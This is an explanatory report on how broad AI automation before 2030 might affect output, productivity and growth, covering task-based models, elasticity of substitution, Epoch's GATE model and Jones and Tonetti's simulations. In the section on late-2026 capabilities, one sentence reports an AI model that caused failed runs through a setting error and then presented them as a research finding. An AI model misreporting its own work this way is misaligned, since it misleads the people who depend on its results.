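# Broad AI automation before 2030: effects on output and investment, and when the economy would register them

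## What would it mean for AI to automate a large share of work before 2030?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Earlier waves moved mostly physical and routine work, such as weaving and bookkeeping arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to writing, programming and analysis, chiefly through large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text. Broad automation means that AI and machines actually do a large share, roughly a third or more, of the work that people now do for pay. As of December 2026, 2030 is about three years away.

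Economists disagree widely about how broad automation would affect output and investment, partly because people use the same words for four different events: AI becomes able to do the work, firms use it for the work, official statistics show the result, and market prices reflect it. These events can be years apart and can happen in a different order. Share prices and interest rates, for example, can move before any firm has changed how it operates, because investors trade on what they expect.

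*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models the share of work AI does as the share it could do multiplied by the fraction of that work firms have handed over to it. If AI could do half of all tasks and firms used it for two-fifths of those, it would be doing a fifth of the work. In the model, the fraction handed over follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first because firms have to check the output, settle who is liable for mistakes and fit the new system into the old ones. Broad automation therefore requires both high capability and high adoption. Even if AI could do 60% of all tasks, firms would have to use it for more than half of those tasks before it did a third of all work.

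### Tasks, jobs and wages

A task is a piece of work that contributes to output, such as drafting a contract or lifting a patient, and a job bundles many tasks. Most economists who study automation follow Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in treating the task as the unit of analysis. In the version of this approach that *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses, either labour or capital does each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper given wages and the price of machines. A task moves to AI when AI becomes the cheaper way of doing it, which may be well after AI is first able to do it.

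Estimates of how much work AI could automate depend heavily on what they count. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reviews two results that look contradictory. By one measure, 80% of US workers hold jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, with the heaviest exposure in well-paid occupations. But Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who looked at the tasks inside each occupation, put only 9–14% of jobs across the richer countries of the OECD at high risk of automation. Their estimate concerned an earlier generation of technology, but the larger difference is that the first measure includes jobs in which only some of the tasks are exposed, and those jobs can still be far from disappearing.

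Different measures of the share of work automated can give very different results, as an invented country of 100 workers shows. Each works 2,000 hours a year. Twenty are analysts who earn $120,000 a year and eighty are care workers who earn $45,000, so annual wages total $6 million. Each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time. Firms then hand six of the analysts' tasks to AI.

AI then does six of the twenty tasks on the country's list, or 30%. It does 12% of the hours, but that work used to earn 24% of all wages because analysts are highly paid. It has affected 20% of jobs and eliminated none. By hours, the country is barely a third of the way to broad automation, though the 30% figure could suggest it is nearly there. For output, the share of wages is usually the most informative figure, since pay is a rough guide to what the work is worth.

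### Counting output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. It includes only final goods and services to avoid double counting. For example, the price of a new car already includes its tyres, so statisticians do not add the tyre factory's sales. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US figures, and its *NIPA Handbook* describes several ways to calculate the same total.

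One route adds up spending. In the invented country, households spend $6.8 million on consumption, firms spend $1.8 million on investment, the government spends $1.7 million, and foreigners buy $1.0 million of exports. Imports are $1.3 million. So:

GDP = consumption + investment + government + exports − imports = 6.8 + 1.8 + 1.7 + 1.0 − 1.3 = $10 million.

Investment here means spending on long-lived assets: buildings, equipment, software, and research and development. Buying shares does not count. Imports are subtracted only to remove foreign production that the other terms already include, though people often take the subtraction to mean that foreign goods make a country poorer. If a firm buys $200,000 of foreign-made servers, investment and imports each rise by $200,000, and GDP does not change.

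The other route adds up income, since every dollar spent on the country's output becomes income for someone involved in making it. Here workers receive $6 million and the owners of capital receive $4 million, which covers profits, interest, rent and an allowance for equipment wearing out. (Real accounts also include taxes on production.) The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is 60%. In practice the two routes use different data and give slightly different answers. BEA generally considers the spending data more reliable, but it also publishes the average of the two.

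GDP leaves out housework, the care of one's own family, and capital gains. If investors in the invented country decided tomorrow that AI would make its companies far more profitable, and share prices doubled, its GDP would still be $10 million because nobody would have produced anything more. This is why the stock market can soar while GDP looks ordinary, without either figure being wrong.

### Growth, real and annualised

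Suppose the country's nominal GDP, which is measured in current prices, rises by about 5% next year to $10.506 million, while prices rise by 3%. Dividing by 1.03 gives $10.2 million in this year's prices, so real GDP, which removes price changes, grows by 2%. Statisticians call the price index they divide by a deflator, and any error in it causes an error in measured real growth.

Recent US figures show why the distinction between nominal and real growth matters. In the third quarter of 2025, nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.3% and real GDP at 4.4%, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). A year later, nominal growth was 6.2% and real growth 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Slower price rises account for nearly all of the fall in nominal growth.

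Those are annualised rates, which BEA calculates by compounding a quarter's growth over four quarters, as if the pace lasted a full year. Real growth of 0.5% in a quarter becomes 2.0% at an annual rate. The 4.3% for the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to growth of 1.1% in the quarter itself (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026).

### Productivity

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In its first year the invented country produces $10 million in 200,000 hours, or $50 an hour. If real output rises by 2% the next year and hours rise by 1%, labour productivity grows by about 1%.

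Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes TFP figures and gives the formula in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook. In its simplest form, TFP growth is output growth, minus capital's share of income times the growth of capital, minus labour's share times the growth of labour. For example, if output and capital each grow by 2%, labour grows by 1%, and capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%, then TFP growth is 2 − (0.4 × 2) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.6%. BLS also adjusts for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

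Labour productivity and TFP can grow at very different rates during a building boom. If firms buy so many servers that capital grows by 6% instead of 2%, while TFP growth stays at 0.6%, output grows by 3.6% and labour productivity by 2.6%. Output per hour grows much faster because the economy has more machines, but its efficiency in turning inputs into output improves no faster than before.

Automation can raise productivity without raising GDP. In the first year of the earlier example, the analysts lose six of their ten tasks. If their freed hours went unused and unpaid and total output stayed at $10 million, hours would fall to 176,000 and labour productivity would rise by about 14%, to $57 an hour. Wages would drop to $4.56 million and the labour share to 46%. If the analysts instead filled those hours with new work at their old pay, and that work added exactly its cost to output, GDP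 would be $11.44 million and the labour share 52%. The AI does the same work in both cases, so the difference in GDP depends on what people do with the freed time. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, the labour share rises when new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over old ones, and falls when they appear more slowly.

### The ordinary pace of growth

Real US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes his chart of income since 1870, which stays close to the 2% trend except during the Great Depression and the rebound around the Second World War. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and none changed the trend for long. Jones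 thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth above 2%, though AI could instead be the next such technology and keep growth at that rate for a while longer.

Total GDP grows somewhat faster than income per person when the population is growing. For either, small differences in the rate compound into very large differences in the result:

| Real growth per year | Years to double | A $10 million economy after three years |
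|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $10.6 million |
| 10% | 7.3 | $13.3 million |
| 30% | 2.6 | $22.0 million |

Economists often call growth above 30% a year explosive. At that rate, an economy would more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029.

### What AI could do in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading systems worked as agents, which carry out a sequence of steps on a computer with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records, research a subject and draft a summary, and install and test software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

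Whole commissions are harder for AI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. That is very fast progress, but about five projects in six still fell short. How long a project takes a person also had little to do with how hard it was for AI. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music to a professional standard.

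Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried giving its own work to AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Every task still needed a person to find and fix mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of runs to return no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models being tested. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

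Such results differ partly because of how they are scored. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Claude Fable 5 satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The same work would score higher on a test that gives partial credit. Its value to employers falls somewhere between the two scores, since a flawed draft can save time if it is quick to check.

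These tests overstate how close broad automation is in some ways and understate it in others. They overstate it because they cover only digital work, while a large part of paid work also involves hands, vehicles or other people in the room. In addition, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole profession. The tests understate it because a project counts as failed if any part of it fails, while firms can automate one part at a time. Epoch, for example, dropped basic chart-making from its test because a model now usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

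*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output and found broad improvement across text-based tasks, which suggests that many of these tasks will become possible to automate at about the same time. That study, too, measured what AI can do, not what firms have adopted. Evidence from late 2026 indicates that AI was not yet doing anywhere near a third of paid work and could not have completed most whole projects unaided. Official figures showed even less effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker*, which follows twelve economic indicators, found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present" in its July 2026 update.

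## How much would output rise if a large share of work became almost free?

If AI took over a large share of paid work, the economy would make a one-time move to a higher level of output. An economy that becomes 10% more productive makes 10% more each year than it otherwise would have, but it grows unusually fast only while the gain is arriving. AI might also raise the growth rate for longer by speeding up research or helping to build more AI, and models that include such feedback can give much larger estimates. The one-time gain is easier to calculate, though well-known estimates of it still differ by a factor of ten.

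### Small savings

Under Hulten's theorem, a small saving on a task raises output by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. In the invented country with a GDP of $10 million, suppose bookkeeping costs firms $500,000 a year, or 5% of GDP. If AI cuts that cost by a fifth, firms save $100,000. The people and machines this frees can make something else, which is also worth about $100,000 if their pay roughly matched the value of their work. Output then rises by 1%, which is 20% of 5%. Economists can use the theorem without knowing how the rest of the economy fits together, as long as markets work well and the change is small.

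Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to AI, using existing estimates of how many tasks it affects and how much it saves on each. Replying to an earlier draft, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the numbers. Both calculations multiply four inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
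| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 57% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |
| **TFP gain per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** |

The estimates differ most on exposure. The 19.9% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who asked which tasks a language model could greatly speed up. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is the less exact figure because it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel use as a stand-in for a share of GDP.

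Acemoglu's figure for the share of tasks in which AI would be worth its cost looks too low. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at current costs, US firms would find AI worthwhile in 23% of tasks involving computer vision. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the share reaches about 50% within ten years, and if they halve every year, it reaches about 80%. These figures are all for systems that interpret images, and they may be different for language models.

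The savings estimates come from a few early experiments. Noy and Zhang found that analysts became 40% more productive with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff became 14% more productive in the first month and at least 25% more productive later. Acemoglu averaged the 40% and 14% gains to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel used the later customer-service figure and added a third study, in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu had excluded that study because it tested such a narrow task.

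Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with every input at its lowest plausible value, and 1.24 with every input at its highest. They also tried a cruder method, which assumes that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. A repeat of Europe's 1920s electricity boom would add 1.3 points a year, and a repeat of the American computer boom that began in the late 1990s would add 0.8. Most other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and these. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) builds its estimate up from 65 US industries and gets as much as 0.9.

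TFP is only part of the gain in GDP, because firms also add capital when AI makes it more useful. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, shows how much this extra capital can add. In its middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the work people do, firms use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts the cost of the work they use it for by about 36% (0.45 on the logarithmic scale used in the calculation). Labour receives 60% of income, so the rule gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. Solving the model exactly gives 2.9%, so the rule is still a good approximation at this size. GDP, however, ends up 8.3% higher. The capital stock is about 14% larger than it would have been without AI, and since capital receives 40% of income, the extra capital explains over half of the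 rise in GDP.

All the experiments behind these estimates tested assistants that helped a person work faster. An AI agent that finishes a task alone could save nearly the whole labour cost. Replacing the 40% saving with 100% in Aghion and Bunel's formula raises the ten-year gain from 6.8% to 17%. But the formula is meant for small changes in cost, so it can't be trusted when a task's cost falls to almost nothing.

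### Large savings and weak links

The rule uses a task's initial share of GDP, but a large fall in the task's cost changes that share. Suppose the price of software falls by 10% relative to everything else, and people respond by raising their relative use of it by 5%. Software's share of their spending then falls. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this response as the percentage rise in a task's relative use for each 1% fall in its relative price. Here σ is about 0.5.

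When σ is below one, a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further cut in its cost adds less to output. When σ is above one, the share grows and each further cut adds more. A low σ means that tasks can't easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited free paperwork still needs nurses, and extra paperwork eventually stops helping. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The best-known early version of this idea is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, partly inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

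The gain from making some tasks free follows from a standard formula for combining tasks. Let X be the amount of work that is about to become free, Z the amount of all other work, and a and b fixed weights. Output Y is then:

Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

In competitive markets, each group's share of spending equals its term in the bracket divided by the sum of both terms. If the work that becomes free starts with a share s, the other term makes up 1 − s of the sum. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as X grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. Only the fraction 1 − s of the original sum remains. Raising that to the outer power gives the new level of output, if the other work stays as it was:

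new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the outer exponent is −1 and the expression becomes 1/(1 − s). Output rises only to a finite level, no matter how much of the free work there is.

Charles Jones uses software as his example in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with an infinite amount of it "we'd be just 2% richer". The formula gives 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Most of that gain would come early, since doubling the amount of software adds 1% to output and quadrupling it adds 1.5%.

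In his slides, Jones states as a general rule that infinite amounts of a task raise GDP by the task's share, but this holds only when σ is close to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the full calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where the gain from infinite software is 0.7% at σ = 0.25 and 6% at σ = 0.75. The 2% share is also probably low, because it relies on figures for the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers at banks and carmakers. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain, which would still be small.

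### Making a third of output free

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives around two-thirds of GDP, and they count half of that as cognitive, so s is one-third. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level.

| σ | Other work stays as it was | Displaced workers move to the other work |
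|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 0.8 | 5.06 | 7.59 |

The middle column is too pessimistic because it assumes that the people who used to do the free work now do nothing. In the right-hand column, they move to the remaining tasks, in a simplified economy where labour is the only input. A third of the workforce joins the other two-thirds, so those tasks get 50% more labour. The free work no longer limits output, so output rises by another 50%, which at σ = 0.5 takes it from 1.5 to 2.25 times its old level. Moving workers in the same way would raise the gain from infinite software from 2% to about 4%.

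In an economy that uses only labour, a third of work accounts for a third of output. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of income, so a third of paid work, which is roughly the threshold for broad automation, is worth about a fifth of GDP. Making that work free, with the other work unchanged, would raise output by 25% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, but by only 8% if it is 0.25.

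The share s matters as much as σ. In the published version of Jones's essay, as the Conversable Economist describes it, replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%, even though that labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives the same 19% when s is one half and σ is 0.2.

The extra growth would last only as long as the transition, and its annual rate would depend on how long that takes. If output rose to 1.5 times its old level over four years, growth would be about 11 percentage points higher each year, and a rise to 2.25 times would add about 22. Over ten years, the same rises would add about 4 and 8 points a year. Even the smallest rise in the table, to 1.14 times the old level, would add over 3 points a year if it took four years, which is more than the economy's usual growth. Over ten years it would add about 1.4 points a year, which could be mistaken for an unusually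 good decade.

### What is known about σ

Nobody has measured σ for AI, so economists infer it from other evidence. Jones and Tonetti start with estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. A review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues suggests an average of 0.3, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper limits for σ because they capture two responses to cheaper machines. Firms use more machines in the tasks machines already do, and they also give machines new tasks. Only the first response counts towards σ, so Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

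Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, a figure that traces back to Humlum's study of three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one, and that some studies of occupations, such as Burstein, Morales and Vogel's, point to the higher end. The output gain depends heavily on this choice. With s at one-third and the other work unchanged, output rises 19% if σ is 0.3 and 158% if σ is 0.7.

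Computers provide a more direct test of whether σ is below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of income on it. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computers took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the fall is strong evidence that σ was below one.

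The history of cheap computing is weaker evidence about AI, because a person always had to decide what the computer should do. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still choose which matrix to invert. An AI agent could take over part of that choosing, so the same weak link might no longer limit the gains from cheap computing, though others would remain.

The right value of σ also depends on how finely one divides the work. A contract that AI reviews is presumably a close substitute for one that a lawyer reviews, even if contract review is a poor substitute for nursing. Korinek and colleagues apply σ = 0.5 to both comparisons, so in their model the contracts that lawyers still review limit the gain from those that AI reviews. That probably understates the gain from AI spreading within a single kind of work. A σ that fits the first few years may also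 be too low for a decade, because people and firms usually find more ways to use an input the longer it has been cheap.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula takes s as given, but some critics think the real disagreement is about s. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that σ stops mattering once machines can also do the remaining work, and expects robots as capable as a typical human worker around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as looking after a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

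Under the formula, if AI and robots made 95% of output free rather than a third, output would rise to 20 times its old level at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3 it would rise to only 3.6 times, because the last 5% would hold back everything else. Bayesian Investor's timing assumes that progress in physical work will follow the rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, which is a guess. But if that guess proved right, even a low σ would give little reason to expect modest gains.

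Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the weak-links model also treats the remaining work as too hard to improve. In Jones and Tonetti's version, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Each task also uses either people or machines, so AI can't make a nurse or an electrician better at the job. This omission could have a large effect. Once the work behind a third of output is free, total output rises in proportion to productivity in the remaining work, so if AI made people 10% more productive there, the multiple at σ = 0.5 would rise from 1.5 to 1.65.

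Other omissions make the figures too high. AI work is never free, since it uses chips, buildings and electricity that the economy has to produce. The Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The right-hand column of the table also assumes that people can do any remaining job as well as those already doing it, and that they need no equipment. But a software engineer would need training to become an electrician, and care homes with 50% more staff but no more beds would not look after 50% more people.

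These obstacles matter most when the change is fast. In Korinek and colleagues' model, displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations, and many are unemployed while they search. If AI took over one third of output in ten years, many workers could retrain or retire, and firms would have time to build more care homes and buy more vans. If it happened in four years, far fewer workers could do so, and firms would have less time to invest. A fast transition would therefore probably bring a gain closer to the middle column of the table at first, and the rest only as workers and capital adjusted.

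## Could growth reach 10% or 30% a year?

Under a formula that applies to two of the main growth models, automation adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth if AI takes over a third of people's remaining work in six to ten years, and about 30 points if it does so in two to three and a half years. Growth can stay high or keep rising after that only if automation leads to further automation. It could do this by raising output, which pays for more machines, and by doing research that makes later machines better.

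Models that include these loops still produce very different growth rates. In Epoch AI's model, world growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth is still only 2.5% in 2075.

### How growth could feed on itself

In an ordinary economy, people are the one input that firms can't manufacture. Suppose the invented country, where capital receives 40% of income, doubles its machines and buildings but keeps the same 100 workers. Under the standard formula, in which output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.4, output grows by about 32%. Doubling them again costs twice as much and raises output by only another 32%. As the stock grows, it needs more repair and replacement, until upkeep absorbs all new investment and growth from investment alone stops.

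If machines could do every task, doubling them would double output. The growth rate would then be the share of output that the country reinvests, times the yearly output from a dollar of machines, minus the fraction of machines that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use values for the United States of 20%, 40 cents and 5%, which give 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. So full automation would leave growth roughly at its current rate if the new machines produced no more per dollar than existing capital does. If a dollar of AI and robots produced $1.50 a year, growth would be 25%. If the machines kept getting cheaper, each dollar would buy more output every year and the growth rate would rise.

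*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this extreme case, in which machines can make more machines, and concludes that automating production would have a dramatic effect even without automated research. But while people still do some tasks, those tasks limit output, so extra machines soon add little. Growth then stays high only as long as machines keep taking over more tasks.

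Research is the other feedback loop. New ideas tend to get harder to find, and Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending has to grow by 3% for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%. The supply of human researchers depends on population and how many people train as researchers, but AI researchers would run on chips, and a growing economy can buy more and more of them.

Most technologies have some feedback of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this ordinary feedback from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without more people or computing power. A true intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time, is more extreme still. A need for people, computing power or data can break the loop at any stage, although higher output can pay for more computing power and data.

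### GATE

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the world economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three parts, which cover compute, automation and production. A technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives the equations.

GATE's compute part turns spending into computing power. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Epoch AI built the model, cost about $30,000 and could do about 10^15 calculations a second. GATE adjusts the number of calculations for software quality, since better methods have halved the computing needed for a given result roughly every 9 to 16 months. Better software improves every chip already in use, while firms must buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. Research on both has diminishing returns, and each chip costs more when the world tries to build very many at once.

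The automation part splits this computing power between training and inference. More computing power for training a model lets AI do more kinds of task. Inference means running the finished model, and more of it gives the economy more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can do. The two can partly replace each other. In the technical paper's example, letting a model use 100 times as much computing on a hard task has the same effect as training it on ten times as much. In the automation part, AI can do any task with enough computing power.

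In the production part, digital workers, people, ordinary capital and natural resources produce output, and some of that output goes back into chips and research. An imaginary planner, who knows what will happen, chooses how much to invest so that people get the most valuable consumption over time. It therefore invests long before AI earns much.

In GATE, a substitution parameter, ρ (rho), represents the strength of weak links. Epoch AI sets it at −0.65, which implies an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use.

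Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in this version world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth becomes explosive, meaning above 30% a year, when AI has automated 50–70% of tasks. Making the weak links considerably tighter usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration. On the default path, growth is 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely".

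To see what might tame these numbers, Potlogea and Ho switched on three frictions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose tasks to AI never move to other ones.

With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around when AI can do everything.

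The 20% and 30% figures need careful reading because GATE counts a task as automated once AI is able to do it. The model has no explicit lag while firms learn to use a technology, so in practice AI would be doing a smaller share of the work than GATE counts as automated. GATE also treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, including lifting and wiring. Jones and Tonetti count about half of paid work as cognitive, so for AI to do 50–70% of tasks would require capable robots as well. The result for explosive growth is therefore much less secure than the one for 20%.

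The 2027 date is the weakest part, because on the default path the planner puts about a fifth of world output into AI in 2025, and actual investment was far lower. The relationship between automation and growth can still hold if the start date is wrong, but only partly, since growth in the model also depends on how quickly that spending raises the level of automation.

### Objections to GATE

The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, praised the model and recommended publication, but he doubted that ρ should stay fixed. People and AI may work together differently as AI improves. An AI that does routine work can make an experienced employee more valuable, and a later version can replace that employee. Potlogea and Ho's runs with tighter weak links partly address this concern, but each run still holds ρ constant. The direction of the error is unclear, because AI that becomes a better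 substitute for people would raise σ and speed up growth, while new work that only people can do would slow it down.

GATE leaves out new tasks. Golub wanted a fuller discussion of how that omission affects the results, and mentioned medical trials for AI-developed drugs as an example of work that automation might create. Jones and Tonetti also use a fixed list of tasks, because adding a required task can lower output when tasks are poor substitutes. That reason applies to GATE too. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers moved from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to a tractor with satellite guidance.

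Golub also objected to the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argued that firms accumulate chips and algorithms, and start or stop copies of a model as needed. His point affects the interpretation of GATE more than its results, because GATE already tracks chips and software separately, with chips that wear out quickly.

His point about the planner matters more in practice. Real companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, so they may invest less than the planner would, but they may invest more when several are racing for a monopoly. Taxes and subsidies also change what firms do. The friction for uncaptured research value addresses underinvestment but not a race. Potlogea and Ho reply to critics in general that others think GATE is too cautious, since it has no productivity growth outside AI and can't represent AI software improving very rapidly while the wider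 economy grows at an ordinary pace. They also worry that adding more and more constraints on growth would amount to choosing the answer in advance. That concern is fair, but a model that puts growth at 23% in 2027 clearly lacks some constraints.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did over the decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

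A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, and 3.6 points faster in private business. If machines had been confined after 1950 to the tasks they already did, 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output even as the machines improved.

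These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers suggest, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost share of TFP growth falls from 87% to 57%. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti had put the gap at 5 points or more and warned that the numbers would change when they improved the ChatGPT step.

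Their model of the future adds both loops. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which makes machines and, to a much smaller degree, people more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, with σ at 0.3 each time.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth first. Jones's May 2026 slides for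 *A.I. and Our Economic Future* revise this path upwards, to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti write as Φ (phi). It measures how much output per person eventually rises when total output grows by 1% and research spending grows with it:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + yearly automation ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Yearly automation here means the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over in a year. It is 1.7% in the simulation based on private business and 4% in the one based on computers. People improve by 0.5% a year, and total output grows by 3%. The first case gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) ÷ 3, or about 1, and the second gives about 2. More exact calculations give 0.95 and 2.06.

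When Φ is below one, each round of extra output funds research that adds a smaller round, and growth settles at a steady rate. When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth keeps accelerating. At 0.95, the steady rate is 19% a year, but the economy takes well over a century to get near it. If Φ were 0.9, the same formula would give 9%, so the long-run rate is too sensitive to the exact value of Φ to be very informative.

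### Objections to Jones and Tonetti

Coey's essay, which also criticised how the model handles bottlenecks, responded to the January draft, in which output in 2040 was only 4% higher than under constant growth. He objects that the model puts all ideas into a single pool, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI. He would also add digital workers as a separate input that investment can build up, much as GATE does. The simulation based on computers partly addresses both points by letting machines improve far faster, but it spreads that improvement across the whole economy.

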